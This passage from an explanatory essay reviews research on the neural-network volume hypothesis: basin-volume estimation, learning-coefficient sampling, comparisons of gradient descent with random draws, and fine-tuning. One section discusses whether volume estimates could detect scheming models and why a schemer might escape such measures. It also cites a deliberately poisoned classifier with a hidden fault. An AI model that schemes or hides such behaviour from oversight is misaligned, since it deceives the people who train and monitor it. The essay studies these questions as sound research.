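Raising r to a high power makes the average depend on a few very rare directions. Suppose a basin has 1,000 dimensions and extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its true volume is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. But almost every random direction mixes both kinds of axis, and the narrow ones limit the distance to about 0.01414. The estimate is therefore about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰, too low by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰. Taking more samples hardly helps, because most estimates are within a few tens of orders of magnitude of each other.

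Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the example, a perfect choice of directions would give exactly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ every time. For real networks, they find the flatter directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, stores for each parameter. In a small network with 4,810 parameters, this method worked much better than using the full Hessian, which gave almost no improvement over random directions. The result surprised them, and they had no firm explanation for it.

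The error is almost entirely underestimation. The probability of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a higher estimate for the same network is nearly always a better one. But one network can still seem to have less volume than another just because its curvatures are more uneven. A basin that extends 0.1 units along all 1,000 axes has the same volume as the one in the example, but the uncorrected method would measure it correctly and place it 850 orders of magnitude above the other.

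The estimate for Pythia 31M, one in 10 to the power of 360 million, also suggests a large error. It is equivalent to about 39 bits for each of the 31 million parameters, more than the 32 bits a computer needs to store a weight at ordinary precision. Either the true volume is much larger, or many trained weights lie where the starting distribution has very low probability.

In Pythia, the estimated volume shrank roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. A basin with no flat directions would follow the same rule, so changing the cutoff did not give a usable count of free parameters. The result also conflicts with estimates of the learning coefficient λ, which are below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence or from the way the starting distribution limits flat directions.

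The sampling method could also produce this result by itself. Even if a quadratic bowl curves in only one direction, a random direction nearly always has a small component along it. The distance to the edge then grows with the square root of the cutoff, and its nth power grows with the cutoff to the power n/2. As long as these distances are small compared with the spread of the starting distribution, the estimates would scale this way however many parameters were free.

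### Volume and performance on new data

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that, among networks that fit their training data, those that do better on new data would have more volume. To test this, they trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that favoured mistakes on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

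The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction for flat directions. Its volume was also smaller when changes in the predictions were measured only on the ordinary training images, so the estimate distinguished two networks that behaved alike on those images.

The order was reversed for much of training. The poisoned network had more volume until about 30,000 steps, when its losses on ordinary new images and on the poison images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra term at first only slowed the poisoned network's learning, since networks tend to lose volume as they learn. In Pythia, the estimated volume dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly.

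A larger volume therefore doesn't indicate a better network if the networks have learned different amounts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, on 10% of them, or on 1%. More data gave better accuracy on new images. All three solutions also fitted the smallest training set, but training on that set alone never found solutions like the two better ones. The paper explains this with the volume hypothesis, proposing that the worst solution belongs to a class with much more volume. This is plausible because a network that fits 60,000 images has to satisfy more constraints than one that fits 600.

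The poisoned network also had to make mistakes on particular images, which could constrain more parameters whatever mechanism it used. So the result is consistent with the volume hypothesis but doesn't show that every network that does badly on new data has a smaller volume than one that does well.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained solution with a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them weakly back toward the solution. The size of the noise determines how far the loss typically rises above its value at the solution.

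With the recommended setting, the walk's probability of visiting a point falls exponentially with n/log n times the point's loss, where n is the number of training examples. If the basin's volume shrinks in proportion to the loss tolerance raised to the power λ, the average loss during the walk is λ(log n)/n higher than at the solution. Multiplying the observed rise by n/log n therefore gives λ. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.05 gives a λ of about 54.

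This calculation also sets the tolerance at which the method measures the basin. If λ is 1,000 and there are a million examples, the typical rise in loss is about 0.014. At that tolerance, directions that would matter only at a much tighter one contribute little to the estimate.

Lau and colleagues checked SGLD against a slower standard sampling method on a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed for every size of dataset. Both methods used the same step size and noise level, so the test mainly shows that calculating the loss on small batches has little effect on the estimates. It doesn't show that the estimates would be correct for a large trained network.

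The pull towards the solution keeps the weights from moving into another basin, but it also biases the estimate of λ. It restricts movement along weakly constrained directions, so they contribute less to λ and look freer than they are. With 10,000 examples and a pull of strength 1, a direction in which moving by one unit raises the loss by 0.00046 would contribute 1/4 to λ instead of the usual 1/2. Many such directions could make the estimate much too low.

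If the walk is too short, the weights don't explore the whole basin and the estimate is again too low. If the steps are too large, the walk can become unstable. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the walk may reach lower losses than its starting point, which can make the estimate of λ negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports having to tune the sampler separately for its experiments to keep it numerically stable. Comparisons between similar networks with the same settings are therefore more reliable than absolute values.

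Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) apply the method to single components in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They vary only the weights of one attention head, and can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the whole training set. In small two-layer transformers, the estimates for different heads were similar at the start of training and later diverged, with distinct patterns for different types of heads.

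This could help locate a mechanism that matters only for some inputs, but the values for separate components don't add up to the value for the whole network. In v·max(0, wx), trained on the input 1 with target 1, varying either weight alone gives a λ of 1/2. Varying both also gives 1/2, rather than 1, because one weight can compensate for the other, so the two separate values reflect the same constraint.

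Compression provides a partial check on these estimates, since a network with many free parameters should still work if its weights are stored imprecisely. Urdshals and colleagues found that higher estimates of λ went with lower compressibility in Pythia models, which supports using λ as a measure of complexity in language models. Their results don't identify the mechanisms that account for that complexity.

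### Planners, heuristics and schemers

None of these studies compared the volumes of a planner and a set of heuristics, or of a scheming model and an honest one. Scherlis and Belrose only hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming and other unwanted hidden behaviour. The poisoned classifier is the closest case, because its hidden fault affected its volume even when measured on images where it behaved normally. But an explicit training term caused that fault, whereas the argument about scheming concerns models that training produces without anyone intending it.

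Comparing the volumes of a planner and a set of heuristics would require two networks with the same architecture, similar behaviour and known mechanisms. Even then, the distance method measures only the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights. It leaves out every other placement of the same mechanism, and any setting that a straight line from the starting point can't reach without the outputs changing too much along the way. The method also accepts any nearby setting with similar outputs, so a schemer's neighbourhood could include networks that behave the same way on the test inputs without scheming.

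### Comparing gradient descent with random draws

Even exact volumes would predict the outcome of training only if gradient descent followed them. Scherlis and Belrose express this with a simple formula. For two sets of networks that both fit the data, A and B, the odds that training ends in A instead of B are

(volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

The density of a region is the probability that training ends there divided by the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution lands there. Drawing random weights until a network fits the data gives equal densities, so any difference between the results of this method and those of gradient descent must come from the ratio of densities. In a moderate version of the volume hypothesis, the ratio of densities may differ from one but has less effect than the ratio of volumes.

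Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures on several tasks. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images, and each counted as a separate function.

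Sampling random networks of this size until one fitted 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million functions from it. The average error on the new images was 1.61% for these functions and 1.88% for gradient descent.

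The two methods also found mostly the same functions. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.7% of the gradient descent runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most common functions, the two methods' probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar though sometimes weaker agreement for other networks and data, including clothing images, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere.

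The agreement is less surprising than it seems given 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so about 100 error rates, one per image, were enough to predict the probability of a whole set of labels. Most of these rates were very low, so much of the agreement could come from both methods often mislabeling the same few images. The comparison also doesn't show whether two networks that assign the same labels use the same mechanism.

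Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew finite networks instead, a procedure they called "guess and check". They used versions of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, using only 2 to 32 training examples. Larger training sets were impractical because fitting them by chance takes too many draws. A classifier that guessed each label at random would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples once in about four billion.

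Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent when the two had similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Without this matching, gradient descent would have done much better, because most of the random solutions had higher losses, according to the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. For larger datasets, they tested two search methods that don't use gradients and again found similar performance. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that these methods don't test volume directly, because they still improve the weights step by step.

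### Width, depth and conflicting results

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of that agreement to the choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Because these weights were unusually large, a network's loss was already low once it classified the training examples correctly, and its gradients were so small that training effectively stopped.

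With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for random draws. From a standard starting distribution with smaller weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of the random draws hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change which class it predicts.

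Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the 16 images, which raised their average accuracy from 82.5% to about 95%. Networks with high accuracy must therefore have been a small part of the volume that fits the data, but gradient descent still reached them. Gradient descent did better than random draws even after a single pass through the data, when training losses were comparable.

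They then varied the size of the networks. The table gives the parameter counts of the MNIST versions of LeNet and summarises how the results changed for LeNet and the two other architectures they tested.

| Change | Parameters | Chance that a random network fits | Accuracy of random networks | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More width | 269 to 43,746 | About the same | Mostly unchanged | Higher |
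| More depth | 198 to 4,753 | Lower | Lower | Lower or unchanged |

The results for width support one part of the counting argument. Adding tens of thousands of parameters hardly changed the share of weight space that fits the data, as one would expect if most of the extra parameters were free. But better solutions didn't take up a larger part of that share in wider networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, which found class boundaries further from the training examples when networks were wider.

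Depth hurt both methods similarly, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do well with enough data.

Chiang and colleagues concluded that random networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result when they adjusted the loss by the size of the weights, as Chiang and colleagues had. But when they adjusted it by how sharply the output can change with the input, accuracy at a given loss fell with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy over all networks that fit the data, which doesn't depend on either adjustment.

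The conflict with Mingard and colleagues is harder to resolve. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues also used 10,000 images, while Peleg and Hein used 16.

The studies also differ in what they counted as fitting the data. In the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the random functions had to give outputs close to fixed target values, one for each class. Peleg and Hein accepted any network that put the training images on the correct side of the boundary, however narrowly. Chiang and colleagues found that among solutions that classified the training data correctly, those with lower loss did better on new images. Random draws might therefore match gradient descent more closely under a stricter definition of fitting. When Mingard and colleagues required only correct labels, the agreement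 was still strong but less close, which they think may be due to a rougher approximation.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) still describes the experimental results on the volume hypothesis as seemingly contradictory. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether the hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

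In theory, randomly drawn networks should do better with more data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the lower bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. In this setting, each weight is limited to a fixed range, and a network of width W and depth D is drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could do the task, the random network's error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. As in the original bounds, the number of examples needed for a given small network grows only in proportion to W.

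The guarantee also holds if an adversary changes m of the training labels. The random network then has to reproduce the wrong labels, but the bound on its error rises only to about W(wD + m)d/n. The proof extends the small network with a part that stores the changed labels, then counts the large networks that contain both. A general mechanism with a few memorised exceptions can therefore have enough volume to guarantee that the random network performs well, although the random network need not be organised this way.

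These bounds are consistent with Peleg and Hein's results. One of their networks had five layers, the widest with 120 units, so W × D is 600 even before multiplying by the size of the smaller network. The bound is therefore uninformative for training sets of 16 or 32 images.

The small tasks also limit what the experiments can show about mechanisms. Guess and check can reveal only solutions common enough to turn up in a feasible number of draws. In this range, gradient descent had a bias strong enough to find solutions that random sampling rarely reached. To outweigh the hypothetical advantage of planners over heuristics, this bias would have to grow along with the volume ratios, and nobody can draw enough random networks to check whether it does.

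### Starting points and early stopping

Training may not find solutions in proportion to their volume, because it stops at the first solution it reaches. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. One set of solutions runs from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0.9 to 0.901, and gradient descent moves to the nearer set. The first set has 100 times the volume of the second, but training ends in each half the time, because starts below 0.5 lead to the first and starts above 0.5 lead to the second.

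The chance that training reaches a solution depends on how many starting points lead there, which can be very different from the solution's volume. If training continued with enough noise to move the weight back and forth between the two sets, the ratio of the times spent in each could approach the ratio of their volumes. Stopping early prevents this. However, stopping early made little difference in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, where results from the Adagrad optimiser matched the random draws about equally well whether training stopped at the first perfect fit or continued for 64 more passes through the data.

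Early stopping also favours whatever training learns fastest. Scherlis and Belrose point out that gradient descent on a quadratic bowl shrinks errors exponentially faster in directions with more curvature. Suppose one mechanism is active on every input and a heuristic on only 1% of them, so the heuristic's parameters have a hundredth of the curvature. When the errors in the first mechanism's parameters have fallen to 0.7% of their original size, those in the heuristic's parameters are still at 95%.

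Rare use therefore increases a heuristic's volume but slows its training. Optimisers such as Adam reduce the difference in speed by taking relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients. This comparison applies only once both mechanisms exist in rough form, so a planner is still hard to build from parts that are useless separately.

### Step size and noise

Gradient descent usually calculates each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Larger steps and smaller batches both increase the effect of the noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that, if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, it would act like a temperature. Training would sample from the Bayesian posterior at a temperature of 1, and at a temperature T it would behave as if it had 1/T as many examples.

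The temperature can determine which mechanism training favours. Suppose there are a million examples, and one mechanism has a λ 50 lower than another's but an average loss 0.001 higher. Under the approximation for Bayesian learners, the mechanism with the lower loss is about 10¹³⁴ times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the mechanism with the lower λ is about 10²⁰⁷ times as probable.

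The noise in real training tends to be stronger in directions with more curvature, so the comparison with temperature is only approximate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes how stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates the posterior. This analysis covers the region around one optimum, but the argument about mechanisms requires training to reach distant basins with probabilities proportional to their volumes.

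Mingard and colleagues also simulated gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. Ordinary gradient descent found every function that this idealised version did, but those functions accounted for only 65.8% of the ordinary runs. They suspect that the tiny steps explain the difference. Tian's networks for modular addition, however, memorised their data at the largest learning rate, although addition appears to have the broader basin. Larger steps must therefore do more than raise the temperature.

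The optimiser may matter as well. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods like Adam partly undo the advantage that the architecture gives to simple functions, by adjusting for how strongly each parameter affects the output. This could explain why such methods often do worse on new data than plain gradient descent. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, any such effect was small, since the functions that Adam and similar methods found still agreed well with the random draws.

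### Fine-tuning an existing model

Developers usually make AI assistants by fine-tuning a pretrained model, so a mechanism's volume near that model's weights may matter more than its volume under the initialization distribution. The two volumes can rank mechanisms in opposite orders.

Suppose one mechanism needs 20 weights and another needs 100, and each of these weights must fall within a window 0.01 wide. If all the weights start from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the windows are near its centre, the 20-weight mechanism has about 10¹⁹² times the volume of the 100-weight one.

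Now suppose a pretrained model already has the 100 weights of the larger mechanism in place, while each of the 20 weights for the smaller one would have to move by 0.05. We can roughly model a short fine-tuning run by letting every weight vary around its pretrained value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The larger mechanism then has about 10⁶⁸ times the volume of the smaller one, even though it constrains five times as many parameters. Longer fine-tuning or larger steps would let the weights move further and reduce this advantage.
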